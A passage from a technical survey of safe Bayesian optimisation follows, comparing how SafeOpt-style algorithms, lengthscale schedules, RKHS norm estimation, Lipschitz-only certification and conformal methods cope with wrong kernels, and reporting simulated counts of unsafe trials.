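Here t₀ is the number of rounds before the model first contains the true function, Γₜ is ½ ln det(I + K/λ) at the current lengthscale, and C depends only on the noise. The first term covers the early rounds, when the confidence bounds may be wrong, by assuming the worst possible regret in each. The second term is the usual regret of GP-UCB.

The schedule g(t) = b(t) = log t satisfies the theorem's conditions. It takes about 55 rounds to correct an initial lengthscale that is four times too long, and about 22,000 rounds to correct one that is ten times too long. A faster schedule corrects the lengthscale sooner but adds exploration later, because the lengthscale keeps shrinking past the right value. If g grows too fast, the no-regret guarantee no longer holds.

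The algorithm gives no safety guarantee. It starts with a lengthscale as long as the whole domain and a norm bound of 1, so its bounds are least reliable at the start. This is when a safe run certifies its first new inputs. The user also can't tell when the unreliable phase has ended, because t₀ depends on the true lengthscale and norm.

A safe version would have to reverse the schedule, starting with a short lengthscale and increasing it when the data justify a longer one. But the data cannot justify a longer lengthscale without a further assumption, as the earlier example of a dip too shallow to detect shows.

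Berkenkamp and colleagues also explain why fitting the lengthscale can fail even with many measurements. A draw from a GP with a stationary kernel varies at a similar rate everywhere, so the model uses measurements from one region to infer how quickly the function varies in all the others. But a function in the RKHS can be almost linear apart from one bump. In their example, the measurements missed the bump and the posterior favoured lengthscales far longer than the true one, although the prior favoured short ones. Even intervals that averaged over this posterior did not contain the function. Capone and colleagues use the posterior to find a range of lengthscales instead of averaging over it. A-GP-UCB can use a fitted lengthscale capped at θ₀/g(t), which improves early performance and keeps the no-regret guarantee.

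### Keeping the longer lengthscales as candidates

Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, reduce the extra regret that comes from shrinking the lengthscale indefinitely. Their algorithm, LB-GP-UCB, keeps a list of candidate lengthscales, each shorter than the one before by a factor of e^(1/d), and adds shorter ones on a schedule g(t). Each round has three steps.

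1. The algorithm picks the candidate whose theoretical regret bound would be lowest after one more use. The bound rises faster for short lengthscales, so it picks them less often.
2. It fits the GP to all the data with that lengthscale and tries the input with the highest upper confidence bound.
3. It compares the average scores obtained with each candidate, and drops a candidate if its average is too low for its regret bound to be true.

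Ignoring constants, the regret bound after T trials with d inputs is d ln g(T) times that of an algorithm given the best lengthscale. For A-GP-UCB, the factor is g(T)ᵈ. With two inputs, 250 trials and g(T) = √T, these factors are 5.5 and 250.

The theorem assumes that the longest candidate is at least as long as the best lengthscale. It also assumes a known noise level, a single lengthscale for all inputs, and a known norm bound at the longest candidate. An extension also searches for the norm bound, on a second schedule. Ziomek and colleagues consider it an open problem to handle unknown noise at the same time.

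The experiments with LB-GP-UCB used a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 on two synthetic functions and two materials-design problems. One synthetic function was one-dimensional, smooth on the right with a hidden peak on the left. Maximum likelihood fitting and averaging over the lengthscale both got stuck at the lower peak, while LB-GP-UCB and A-GP-UCB found the higher one. On a five-dimensional function, maximum likelihood chose lengthscales that were too long and A-GP-UCB chose ones that were too short, compared with an estimate from 10,000 samples of the function. LB-GP-UCB stayed close to that estimate for all three schedules tested.

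LB-GP-UCB's rule for dropping candidate lengthscales would be dangerous in SafeOpt. LB-GP-UCB keeps using a lengthscale that is too long until a shorter one yields clearly better scores. This delay is harmless if it only means missing better scores, but SafeOpt would meanwhile use the long lengthscale to certify inputs, and certifying an unsafe input could cause harm.

If the user knows a lower limit on the lengthscale, always using that limit is a good choice for safety but not for regret. The original SafeOpt proof applies without change if B is valid at that lengthscale. Wang and de Freitas proposed an algorithm in 2014 for the case of a known lower limit, but Ziomek and colleagues point out that its regret bound is no better than that of always using the limit.

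Searching over lengthscales does not correct a wrong ν, the parameter that sets the smoothness of a Matérn kernel. In 2023, Liu and Singh proved that no algorithm can achieve the best possible regret in two RKHSs of different smoothness without knowing which of them contains the function.

### Functions that are close to the RKHS

A function with a kink has an infinite norm under a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, but a function of finite norm may be very close to it. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) therefore assumes only that some function f̃ with norm at most B is within ε of the true function f at every input.

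Each measurement of f is then a measurement of f̃ with an extra error of at most ε. This error is not random, so it does not average out. The weights q = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x) that the GP mean gives to the measurements satisfy

Σ qᵢ² ≤ σ²(x)/λ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the extra errors shift the mean by at most

ε Σ|qᵢ| ≤ ε √t · σ(x)/√λ

Bogunovic and Krause add ε√t/√λ to the multiplier β after t measurements. With ε = 0.05 and √λ set to a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the added term is 2.7 after 30 measurements and 5 after 100.

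The resulting interval is for f̃. Safety depends on f, which can be lower than f̃ by ε, so a safe algorithm would also have to subtract ε from the lower bound. If ε and B are correct, the adjusted bound holds at all inputs and after every measurement, as SafeOpt requires. This follows directly from the paper's lemma, although the paper's theorems are about regret.

The √t term can widen the interval as the run continues, because measurements deep inside the safe set hardly reduce σ(x) beyond the set's edge, but each one raises the multiplier. SafeOpt prevents this widening by intersecting the new interval with the earlier, narrower ones. A user can also calculate ε Σ|qᵢ| directly. This value never exceeds the published term and is often much smaller, and close to a single measurement it is only about ε.

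The user still has to know ε, which depends on B. For example, a function might have slope −1 on one side of a corner and +1 on the other. Replacing the corner with a parabola that stays within ε of the function makes the square root of the integral of the squared second derivative equal to 1/√ε. Dividing ε by four therefore doubles this part of the norm. An engineer who can't determine B for a smooth function now has to determine both B and ε.

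For an unknown ε, Bogunovic and Krause propose a second algorithm that works in episodes of doubling length. In each episode it repeatedly samples the input with the largest standard deviation, then discards inputs that look worse than the best one. It uses the ordinary β, so its bounds may be wrong and it may discard the true optimum. They prove that a nearly optimal input always remains, which limits the regret to roughly the level for known ε. This does not guarantee safety, because the algorithm deliberately samples the most uncertain inputs and relies on bounds that may be invalid.

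In both cases, the regret bound over T trials includes a term proportional to εT. A proof shows that no algorithm can avoid such a term in general, so the average regret may never reach zero.

### A kernel that is slightly wrong

In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe derived confidence bounds that allow for a limited mismatch between the kernel in use and the correct one. The earlier proof for exact measurements gives a simple version of such a bound. Suppose f has norm at most B under the true kernel k, but the user computes the GP with another kernel k̃ that differs from k by at most η for every pair of inputs. The GP mean still has the form Σ qᵢ f(xᵢ), with weights calculated from k̃, and its error is at most B times the norm of k(·, x) − Σ qᵢ k(·, xᵢ). Expanding the square of that norm and replacing k with k̃ changes it by at most η(1 + Σ|qᵢ|)², which gives

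|f(x) − μ̃(x)| ≤ B √( σ̃²(x) + η (1 + Σ|qᵢ|)² )

This protects both safety and the quality of the optimum, even if the function has an infinite norm under k̃. With noisy measurements, the noise term is unchanged because it depends only on the kernel in use.

The bound is useful only when the kernel error is small. If the true kernel is SE with lengthscale 1 and the user assumes 1.1, η is 0.07. Near a single measurement, Σ|qᵢ| is about 1, so the half-width is about 0.53B, no matter how precise the measurement is. If the user assumes a lengthscale of 2, η is 0.47 and the half-width is 1.37B. No function of norm B can exceed B, so with a safety threshold of 0 the algorithm could not certify anything there. The user also has to know η, which requires knowing how far the true kernel could be from the assumed one.

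### Why samples give only a lower limit on the norm

All these bounds that could protect safety still need a value for B. For exact measurements, let s be the function of smallest norm that passes through the data. The difference f − s is zero at every measured input, which makes it orthogonal to s, so

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖²

The data determine the first term, which gives the lower limit on ‖f‖ mentioned earlier. The second term can have any size, because f may have a spike where nobody has measured. An upper limit on ‖f‖ is therefore always an assumption about the unmeasured part, f − s. The Lipschitz and conformal methods in the next section do not use B, but they need other assumptions.

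### Estimating the norm with random functions

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates B during a safe run by generating random functions that fit the data. After t measurements, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It builds m random functions, each a sum of N bumps k(·, xₛ). In the experiments m is 1,000 and N is 500 for a domain of length 1.
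2. The first t bumps sit at the inputs already tried. The other N − t get random centres in the domain and random weights between −1 and 1. The algorithm then sets the first t weights so that the function passes through the measurements, up to noise.
3. It calculates the norm of each function and sorts the norms.
4. It discards the r largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as Bₜ. A neural network trained on artificial functions can raise this value as an extra precaution, but the theorems do not depend on it.

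The choice of r comes from the scenario approach, which replaces an unknown constraint with randomly sampled ones. Let Q be the value that a random norm exceeds with probability γ. The estimate Bₜ is below Q only if at most r of the m norms exceed Q, and the probability of that is

Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(m, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)^(m−i)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. The algorithm picks the largest r for which this sum is at most κ. With γ = 0.1, κ = 0.01 and m = 1,000, it can discard almost 80 norms. If the true norm is one more draw from the same distribution, then with confidence 99% over the random functions, Bₜ is large enough with probability at least 90%.

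The rest of the algorithm resembles SafeOpt, except that it replaces the Lipschitz constant with a limit based on the norm. Between inputs a and a′, a function of norm at most Bₜ can change by at most

Bₜ √( k(a, a) + k(a′, a′) − 2k(a, a′) )

Under the safety theorem, all trials in a run are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), with confidence at least 1 − κ. This bound is 89% for the values used in the experiments, including δ = 0.01, so the theorem allows about one run in nine to include an unsafe trial. That is a high rate for equipment that a single failure could destroy.

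The proof has a gap in the step from one round to the whole run. This step relies on Bₜ, the smallest estimate so far, being as reliable as each single estimate. But the smaller of two estimates is large enough only if both are, and two estimates that are each large enough 90% of the time could both be large enough as little as 80% of the time. The printed algorithm instead keeps the larger value, but the initial value is infinite, so Bₜ would never fall.

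The formulas for the interval also use inconsistent noise variances. The GP uses a noise variance of σ², but the multiplier β is correct for a variance of σ. With σ = 0.01 and one measurement, the printed formula gives β = B + 0.4, while Abbasi-Yadkori's formula gives β = B + 4.3 for that GP.

### Is the true norm like the random ones?

The theorem depends on what Tokmak and colleagues call Assumption 2: in every round, given the data, the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from one distribution. The split of ‖f‖² into a measured and an unmeasured part makes this assumption easier to judge. For exact measurements, every random function has the same measured part, ‖s‖². The rest comes from the random bumps, and its average square is

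(N − t)/3 × the average of σ²(x) over the domain

for a signal variance of 1. This quantity does not depend on the measured values. Before any measurements, N = 500 gives a root-mean-square norm of about 13. If a safe run has measured the left half of the domain densely and not entered the right half, the unmeasured part is still about 8 for the kernel in their experiments. Allowing weights between −2 and 2 would double both figures. The user's choice of N and the range of the weights therefore largely determines what the algorithm assumes about the unexplored region.

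If f is one fixed function, the scenario argument works only if its norm is at most Q. So Q is still a norm bound, although it adjusts to where the measurements lie. Suppose the drone's score function has a steep drop outside the safe set that gives it a norm of 50. The random functions will almost never have a norm this large, and no safe measurement will raise the estimate until the algorithm gets close to the drop.

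Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from nature's distribution of functions, and that their assumption in effect puts a prior on f, which makes their method essentially Bayesian. They argue that every useful bound has to restrict the function somehow, and that SafeOpt does so with a fixed guess, while their method uses data. A user can also choose N and the weights generously enough to cover a wide range of functions. With N = 500, the norm could in principle be as high as 500.

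They are right that some restriction is unavoidable, and a rule that tightens as measurements accumulate is more useful than a fixed guess. But choosing N and the weights generously is much like choosing a large B, and engineers have no better basis for either choice. The stated 90% is also meaningful only to someone who accepts the prior. Tokmak's later paper with Wenzel and Fiedler lists the method among those that treat the function as random, and considers that approach unsuitable for many control problems.

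### Local norms, simulations and a pendulum

A single norm for the whole domain can be too cautious, because the steepest behaviour often occurs in unsafe regions that the algorithm will never enter. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a at every step, which settles if a = 0.9999 and diverges if a = 1.0001, so a tiny change in a can alter the score drastically. They therefore place several cubes of increasing size around each measured input, estimate a norm in each cube using only the data inside it, and choose the next trial from all the cubes.

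A smaller region also allows a finer grid, so the method can handle more inputs than SafeOpt. But after 30 measurements with three cubes each, it relies on estimates for 90 cubes plus the full domain, and an error in any of them can lead to an unsafe trial. The proof covers each region separately and does not calculate the probability that all the estimates hold. The number of random bumps also falls in proportion to the width of the cube, so in a cube of width 0.1 the random functions have a norm of only about 4 before any data.

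One test of the norm estimate used 200 generated functions with norms between 1 and 10, measured at random inputs. The algorithm underestimated two of the norms, far fewer than the theorem allows. The test was favourable because random functions with a typical norm of 13 should usually have larger norms than the test functions. The measurements also came from the whole domain, whereas a safe run would measure only within the safe set.

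They then compared the full algorithm with SafeOpt on a function with norm 5. With B = 25, SafeOpt stayed safe but did not find the optimum in the available trials. With B = 1, it made unsafe trials. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. It also stayed safe in another test where its kernel differed from the one that generated the function, a case the theorems do not cover.

Tokmak and colleagues also tested the algorithm on six robot simulations, which were closer to practice. They trained a controller for each, changed the simulated physics (for example, by adding wind to a lunar lander), and used the algorithm to correct the controller's output by adjusting between one and eight numbers. The algorithm improved every controller without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often violated the safety threshold with a small B, and usually explored too little or stopped early with a large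 B.

The hardware experiment used a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a horizontal arm that a motor rotates. The algorithm tuned two gains of the controller that keeps the rod upright, starting from one safe pair and using a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and a lengthscale of 0.2 on a domain scaled to length 1. In 30 iterations, it improved the controller considerably and ran no unsafe trials. The true norm for this pendulum is unknown, so the result shows that the algorithm can work on a real machine but not that its norm estimates were large enough.

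### Extrapolating the norm from finer grids

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, replace the random functions with an assumption about smoothness. They measure f without noise on a series of ever finer grids and calculate the norm of the smallest interpolating function s on each. These norms rise towards ‖f‖. If f is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, the missing part shrinks at least as fast as a power of the grid spacing h:

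‖f − s‖ ≤ C h^p, for some C and some p > 0

This faster convergence for smoother functions is called superconvergence, and it allows the norm to be extrapolated. Suppose the squared norms on three grids, each twice as fine as the last, are 8, 12 and 14. If the increases keep halving, the squared norm will approach 16, so the norm is about 4.

Their first algorithm fits such a curve to the squared norms and takes its limit as the estimate. The second, meant to give an upper bound, fits a power of h to the norm of the difference between successive interpolating functions, then adds up cautious estimates of all the future increases.

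The theorem covers kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space, such as the Matérn family, but not the SE kernel. The user doesn't need to know how much smoother the function is. But the theorem guarantees only that some constant C exists, and its value cannot be determined from finitely many grids. A spike between grid points would still go unnoticed. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms are partly heuristic for this reason, and compare them to using a normal approximation with a finite sample.

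They tested the algorithms with three Matérn kernels on six functions of one input and three functions of two inputs. Where they could calculate the true norm, the second algorithm's result was always within 0.6% of it. For sin(2πx) with the smoothest kernel, for instance, it gave 65.03, and the true value was 64.69. They report that this algorithm always gave an upper bound, but their table has one exception. For the same function with the roughest kernel, it gave 4.49873, slightly below the true 4.49880, even with a very dense grid.

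In a control example, they estimated the norm of a slow controller for a simulated chemical reactor, which they aimed to replace with a fast approximation. The first algorithm gave a norm of 46. With B set to 46, they fitted an interpolating function to 50 random points and found no bound violations on a grid of 10,000 points.

These conditions are far easier than those of a safe run. The function must be safe to evaluate everywhere, and the measurements must be exact. The tests also used many points, up to 513 for one input and 6,561 for two. Keeping the two-input spacing for six inputs would require about 280 billion. The method therefore suits functions that a computer can calculate, such as the reactor's controller. An engineer could also apply it to a simulator and use the resulting norm as B for the real machine, but would then have to assume that the real score function is no more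 complex than the simulated one.

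## Safety guarantees that do not depend on the kernel

An engineer who has no valid norm bound can use a safety guarantee that does not depend on the kernel. The GP still guides the search, so a wrong kernel may waste trials, but it does not invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee needs another basis, which brings its own assumptions.

### Certifying inputs by slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), which keeps the Lipschitz rule of the original SafeOpt but starts from the measured value instead of the GP's lower bound. Let E be the largest possible measurement error. After a reading yₜ at xₜ, an input x joins the safe set if

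yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h

The proof takes three lines.

1. The function falls by at most L per unit of distance, so f(x) ≥ f(xₜ) − L·d(xₜ, x).
2. The reading is at most E too high, so f(xₜ) ≥ yₜ − E.
3. Together these give f(x) ≥ yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x), and the rule makes the right-hand side at least h.

The safety guarantee does not depend on the kernel, the norm bound B or the multiplier β. If L and E are correct, every trial in every run is certain to be safe. The user can refit the lengthscale or change β during the run, because these changes affect only which of the certified inputs is chosen.

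In the earlier cosine example, with a threshold of 0, a GP with a fitted lengthscale certified inputs up to about 3.8, although the cosine is negative just beyond 1.57. LoSBO can use L = 1 because the cosine's slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. With E = 0.1 and a reading of 0.955 at x = 0.3, it certifies inputs up to 1.155. If the next reading, at 1.155, equals the true value of 0.404, the safe set grows to 1.459. It stalls near 1.47, where the cosine is 0.1 and subtracting E leaves 0, unless a later reading is too high. LoSBO's rule uses each reading separately, so repeated readings don't average out the noise as they would in a GP.

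Noise can push a reading below the threshold h even at a safe input, which may lead a user to trigger a needless emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest setting E to twice the noise limit. The function value at every newly certified input is then far enough above h that noise cannot push a reading below it.

A slope limit allows many functions that the common kernels exclude, such as a controller's score with a kink. The proof also works if we replace L·d with a curve that rises more steeply at short distances, or let the noise limit vary between inputs. No version covers functions with sudden jumps.

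### Who knows L and E?

One objection is that the user must now supply two unknown numbers instead of one. If the user sets L to 0.5 in the cosine example, the algorithm uses the reading at 0.3 to certify inputs up to 2.01, where the cosine is −0.43. The algorithm also cannot safely estimate L as it runs, because the measurements needed to find the steepest slope must be safe too.

Fiedler and colleagues reply that engineers can interpret these numbers. L limits how sensitive the machine's performance is to its settings, and control engineers already work with such limits. Unlike B, L does not depend on the kernel. In their 2025 paper, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and add that users have to judge the assumptions case by case.

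This reply is convincing when f is a temperature or a pressure whose response to a setting obeys known physics. It is weaker when f is a score computed from a whole flight, which can change abruptly when the controller becomes unstable. But on a domain without gaps, L has to limit the slope only where f is above the threshold, so the proof holds however far the score drops below it.

The noise limit E can also be a problem, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and E = 0.3, there is a 4% chance that at least one of 30 readings is more than E too high, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

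A cautiously large L slows the search, which Fiedler and colleagues accept as unavoidable with any such numerical assumption. Suppose the score falls towards the threshold in a straight line and the readings are exact. If L is twice the true slope, each step covers half of the remaining distance, so four steps cover more than 90% of the initial distance. If L is ten times the true slope, covering 90% takes 22 steps.

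LoSBO also lacks a proof that it finds the best input it can safely reach. SafeOpt's proof relies on the GP's intervals to expand the safe set, so it does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they saw no such cases in their simulations, and LoSBO made no unsafe trials there. One possible cause is a GP whose upper bound is too low near the edge of the safe set. LoSBO then does not classify the inputs there as potential expanders and may never measure them. The user can raise β to correct this without endangering the machine.

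### Widening the bound after a violation

Conformal prediction methods adjust a model's prediction intervals according to how often those intervals fail. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies them to SafeOpt. The user sets the number of trials T and the share α of them that may be unsafe. An input x is safe if q(x) ≥ 0, where q is a function separate from the objective. When q is measured exactly, each round has three steps.

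1. The algorithm certifies the initial safe set S₀ and every input whose lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) is at least 0, then chooses one as SafeOpt does.
2. It updates a caution level c, where vₜ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe:

   cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + η(vₜ − α′)

3. It chooses β so that a Gaussian variable lies within β standard deviations of its mean with probability cₜ₊₁. If the caution level is 0 or below, β is 0. If it is 1 or above, β is infinite and only S₀ remains certified.

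The user chooses the step size η and a starting level c₁ below 1. The internal target α′ is slightly stricter than α:

α′ = (αT − 1 − (1 − c₁)/η) / (T − 1)

For T = 50, α = 0.3, η = 2 and c₁ = 0, α′ is 0.28. An unsafe first trial raises the caution level to 1.45, so the next trial must come from S₀. After that trial β is 1.6, after a second safe trial it is 0.45, and after a third it is 0. With β = 0, the algorithm certifies every input whose predicted mean is at least 0, so a run of safe trials leads it to take more risk.

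Zhang and colleagues prove that at most a share α of the T trials is unsafe, whatever the function and the kernel. To see why, let V be the number of unsafe trials and s the round of the last one. The caution level before that trial must have been below 1, since otherwise the algorithm would have chosen an input from S₀. Adding up the earlier updates gives

c₁ + η(V − 1 − α′(s − 1)) < 1

Solving for V and using s ≤ T gives V < 1 + (1 − c₁)/η + α′(T − 1), and the right-hand side equals αT by the definition of α′.

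This argument holds only if α′ is at least 0. The theorem is stated for every α above 0, but it cannot hold if αT is below 1, because the first trial uses a finite β and may be unsafe. For a drone with 30 flights, the strictest possible guarantee is therefore at most one crash, and α = 0.1 allows three. Limiting the rate of violations is a much weaker guarantee than ruling them out, and it is useless if the first violation destroys the machine.

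The theorem also does not limit when the violations happen. In the example above, ten safe trials in a row lower the caution level to −5.5. Three unsafe trials in a row can then occur without widening the interval, and a fourth raises β only to 0.37. The proof also does not use the GP's predictions. An algorithm that tried inputs at random until it reached the permitted number of violations, and then returned to S₀, could have the same guarantee. A good kernel helps the GP-based algorithm learn more from each violation.

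Noisy measurements of q do not show with certainty which trials were unsafe, so the algorithm counts every reading below a positive cutoff as a violation. For 25 trials and a 90% guarantee, the cutoff must be 2.6 noise standard deviations if the noise is Gaussian. The user must know a limit on the probability of large measurement errors. Zhang and colleagues also show how to estimate that limit from separate noise samples, but for these 25 trials it would take about 85,000 samples to be 95% confident of the estimate.

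### The same wrong kernel in both algorithms

Zhang and colleagues compared their algorithm with SafeOpt on a constraint function of one input. The function was a sum of ten bumps with a lengthscale of 0.9, and its RKHS norm was 1.69. Both algorithms used an SE kernel with either the correct lengthscale or one of 2.7, which is three times too long. At the longer lengthscale, the function's RKHS norm is infinite, so no value of B is valid. The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 random objective functions.

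In runs of 20 trials with exact measurements of q, SafeOpt had no unsafe trials when the lengthscale was correct and B was at least 1.69. With a smaller B or the wrong lengthscale, more than 10% of its trials were unsafe. The conformal algorithm stayed within its 10% limit with either lengthscale. With the correct model, it found slightly better inputs than SafeOpt, reaching 84.5% of the best possible value compared with SafeOpt's 83% or so.

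Longer runs of 50 trials used B = 1.69 and the wrong lengthscale, and allowed up to 30% of trials to be unsafe. The conformal algorithm's cumulative rate of unsafe trials stayed below 30% throughout. SafeOpt's rate exceeded 30% for a considerable part of the run but had fallen below it by the end. SafeOpt therefore also met the limit that the conformal theorem guarantees, but not its own guarantee of no unsafe trials. The conformal algorithm reached 97.5% of the best value by trial 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% by trial 25.

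A larger B did not reliably make SafeOpt safe. With noisy measurements, the wrong lengthscale and B set to ten times the norm, SafeOpt met its safety requirement only when the noise variance was at least 0.1. The extra noise helped because SafeOpt's β grows with the assumed noise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested film recommendations, counting a film as unsafe if the user rated it below 4 out of 5. They used real ratings from ten users, with 100 recommendations for each. SafeOpt, with B = 3, recommended some unsafe films despite its target of none, while the conformal algorithm kept the share of unsafe films within each limit they set. A tolerated rate suits this problem because a bad recommendation does little harm and the user's rating reveals it at once. In a simulated chemical reactor, where the settings were temperature and pH, SafeOpt again met its requirement only when the noise was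 large.

### Confidence sets for any prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, use the GP prior to build a set that remains valid even if that prior is wrong. Let pₜ(f) be the probability density of the first t readings if f is the true function. For each candidate f, they calculate

Rₜ(f) = the average of pₜ(g)/pₜ(f) over random functions g from the GP prior

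The ratio Rₜ(f) is the prior density of f divided by its posterior density, so it is small if the data have made f more plausible. The user chooses a class F of functions, and the confidence set contains every f in F for which Rₜ(f) is below 1/δ. The proof concerns the ratio at the true function.

1. Before any data, the ratio is 1. A new reading y multiplies each term of the average by p(y|g)/p(y|f), the density of y under g divided by its density under f.
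2. Given the past, y has density p(y|f), so the expected value of this factor is ∫ p(y|g) dy = 1. The expected next value of the ratio therefore equals its current value, which makes it a martingale.
3. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the set therefore contains the true function after every reading, even though the algorithm uses earlier readings to choose its inputs. The norm-based proof uses the same kind of random quantity. Here the prior only provides weights for the average, so a poor prior enlarges the set but does not invalidate it.

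A single measurement is enough to show the drawback. Suppose the true value at some input is 1, the measured value is also 1, and the noise standard deviation is 0.1. The table compares the GP's 95% interval with the confidence set for δ = 0.05.

| Assumed prior standard deviation of f | GP's 95% interval | Confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 to 1.19 | 0.66 to 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.25 to 1.75 |

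In the first row, the prior is reasonable, and the confidence set is about 1.7 times as wide as the GP's interval. In the second row, the prior makes a value of 1 very unlikely. The GP's interval narrows and misses the true value, while the confidence set widens and contains it.

The second step of the proof requires the noise model to be correct. If the true noise standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the expected factor for a function g that differs from f by one assumed standard deviation is 4.5 instead of 1. The ratio at the true function then tends to grow, and the set can exclude that function. Neiswanger and Ramdas saw such failures in a simulation with doubled noise, but none when the noise was half the assumed level. Raising the ratio to the power 0.75 gave promising results. For δ = 0.05, this is equivalent to increasing the cutoff from 20 to 54. The higher cutoff leaves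 more room for error, but their proof does not cover the doubled noise.

The class F matters even more for safe exploration, because the ratio depends on f only at the inputs already measured. Without F, the set would allow any value at an untried input. Neiswanger and Ramdas suggest defining F by a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant, and leave the choice to the user. Their method does not require a correct prior, but it still requires B, L or a similar limit to certify an untried input as safe.

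To make the set easy to compute, the simulations replace the explicit class with a 1% increase in the signal variance of the prior density in the ratio's numerator. This change multiplies the ratio by a factor that grows rapidly with the function's norm under the assumed kernel, so it excludes functions with large norms. The set therefore depends on the assumed kernel again, and the proof no longer fully applies.

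In their main simulation, the true function came from an SE model with a lengthscale of 1, but they gave the GP a lengthscale of 3. The GP's band was overconfident after three readings and still missed parts of the function after dozens. The confidence set, computed with the shortcut, was very wide at first, then narrowed around the function. This single example does not provide a coverage rate. They also tested the method in ordinary Bayesian optimization. With a wrong prior, the usual algorithm failed to find the minimum, and using the confidence set reduced this problem. With the right prior, both algorithms found the minimum, but the usual one was faster.

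### Choosing between the three

| | LoSBO | Online conformal method | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be correct | L, E and S₀ | S₀, and exact readings or a known limit on large errors | The noise model and the class F |
| Promise | No unsafe trials | At most αT unsafe trials out of T (with noise, with probability 1 − δ) | The true function is in the set after every reading, with probability 1 − δ |
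| Cost in exploration | Small steps if L is cautious, and no proof of finding the best reachable input | Returns to S₀ after violations, sometimes for several trials | Wider intervals, even when the prior is right |

LoSBO is the most direct choice for a machine that cannot survive a single failure, if an engineer can justify a value for L. The conformal method requires much less knowledge and suits cases where failures do little harm and are visible. The confidence sequence could also support a safe algorithm if F were the set of functions with slopes of at most L. The user would then need a Gaussian noise model instead of a fixed limit E, and repeated readings at one input would narrow the bound there, unlike under LoSBO's rule. Computing the lowest value that such a set allows at each untried input would be harder than LoSBO's single subtraction, and Neiswanger and Ramdas list finding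 tractable choices of F as an open problem.

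## Violations counted in simulations and in trials on real equipment

The theorems do not give the probability that an ordinary SafeOpt run, with a rule-of-thumb multiplier, will try an unsafe input. Simulations can estimate this probability because the experimenter knows the true function and can repeat a run thousands of times with fresh noise. Trials on real machines are closer to what users care about, but each is usually a single run on an unknown function.

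### Broken bounds with the correct kernel

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the common multiplier β = 2 without running a safe algorithm. They generated 100 functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a norm of 10 under an SE kernel with a lengthscale of 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 random inputs, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. They fitted a GP to each dataset with the same kernel, lengthscale and noise variance, so only the multiplier was incorrect. They then checked on a fine grid whether μ(x) ± 2σ(x) contained the whole function.

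On average, the bounds failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. That average is unsurprising in itself, because a multiplier of 2 is meant to give about 95% coverage at a single input. If an interval fails independently 5% of the time at each of ten inputs, it will fail at one or more of them about 40% of the time.

The spread in the number of failures is more worrying, with a standard deviation of 3,882. If the bounds had always failed for some functions and never for the others, the same average would give a standard deviation of about 4,450. The actual figure is fairly close to that, so the bounds probably failed in most datasets for some functions and in hardly any for many others. A user with a function of the first kind can't count on the noise in their dataset happening to let the bounds hold.

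The large norm makes this possible. For a function of norm 1, the GP's error, excluding the part due to noise, is at most one standard deviation, so β = 2 leaves one standard deviation for the noise. For a function of norm 10, the same error can reach ten standard deviations, depending on the function's shape. Functions of norm 1 would have produced far fewer violations, and nobody knows which norm is typical of real machines.

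### From broken bounds to unsafe runs

Fiedler and colleagues counted safety violations by running SafeOpt on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 iterations per run. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that every function had both safe and unsafe regions. The algorithm used the original Lipschitz rule, with a constant 10% above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid.

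They compared β = 2 with Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for a version that uses Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier and δ = 0.01. They ran this version with a norm bound that was too low, correct or too high. The last column of the table shows LoSBO, which certifies inputs by slope alone. Final performance is the true value of the input that the model predicts is best, as a share of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum.

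| | SafeOpt, β = 2 | Real-β, B = 2.5 | Real-β, B = 10 (correct) | Real-β, B = 20 | LoSBO, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, average over functions | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

The guarantee applies to each function separately, so an average failure rate below the permitted rate does not show that it held. With B = 2.5, the average was 0.859%, below the 1% that δ = 0.01 permits, but the worst function's failure rate was 13 times the permitted rate. These figures imply that at least seven of the 100 functions must have had unsafe runs. Where the average was 3.95% and the maximum 28.62%, at least 14 must have had them.

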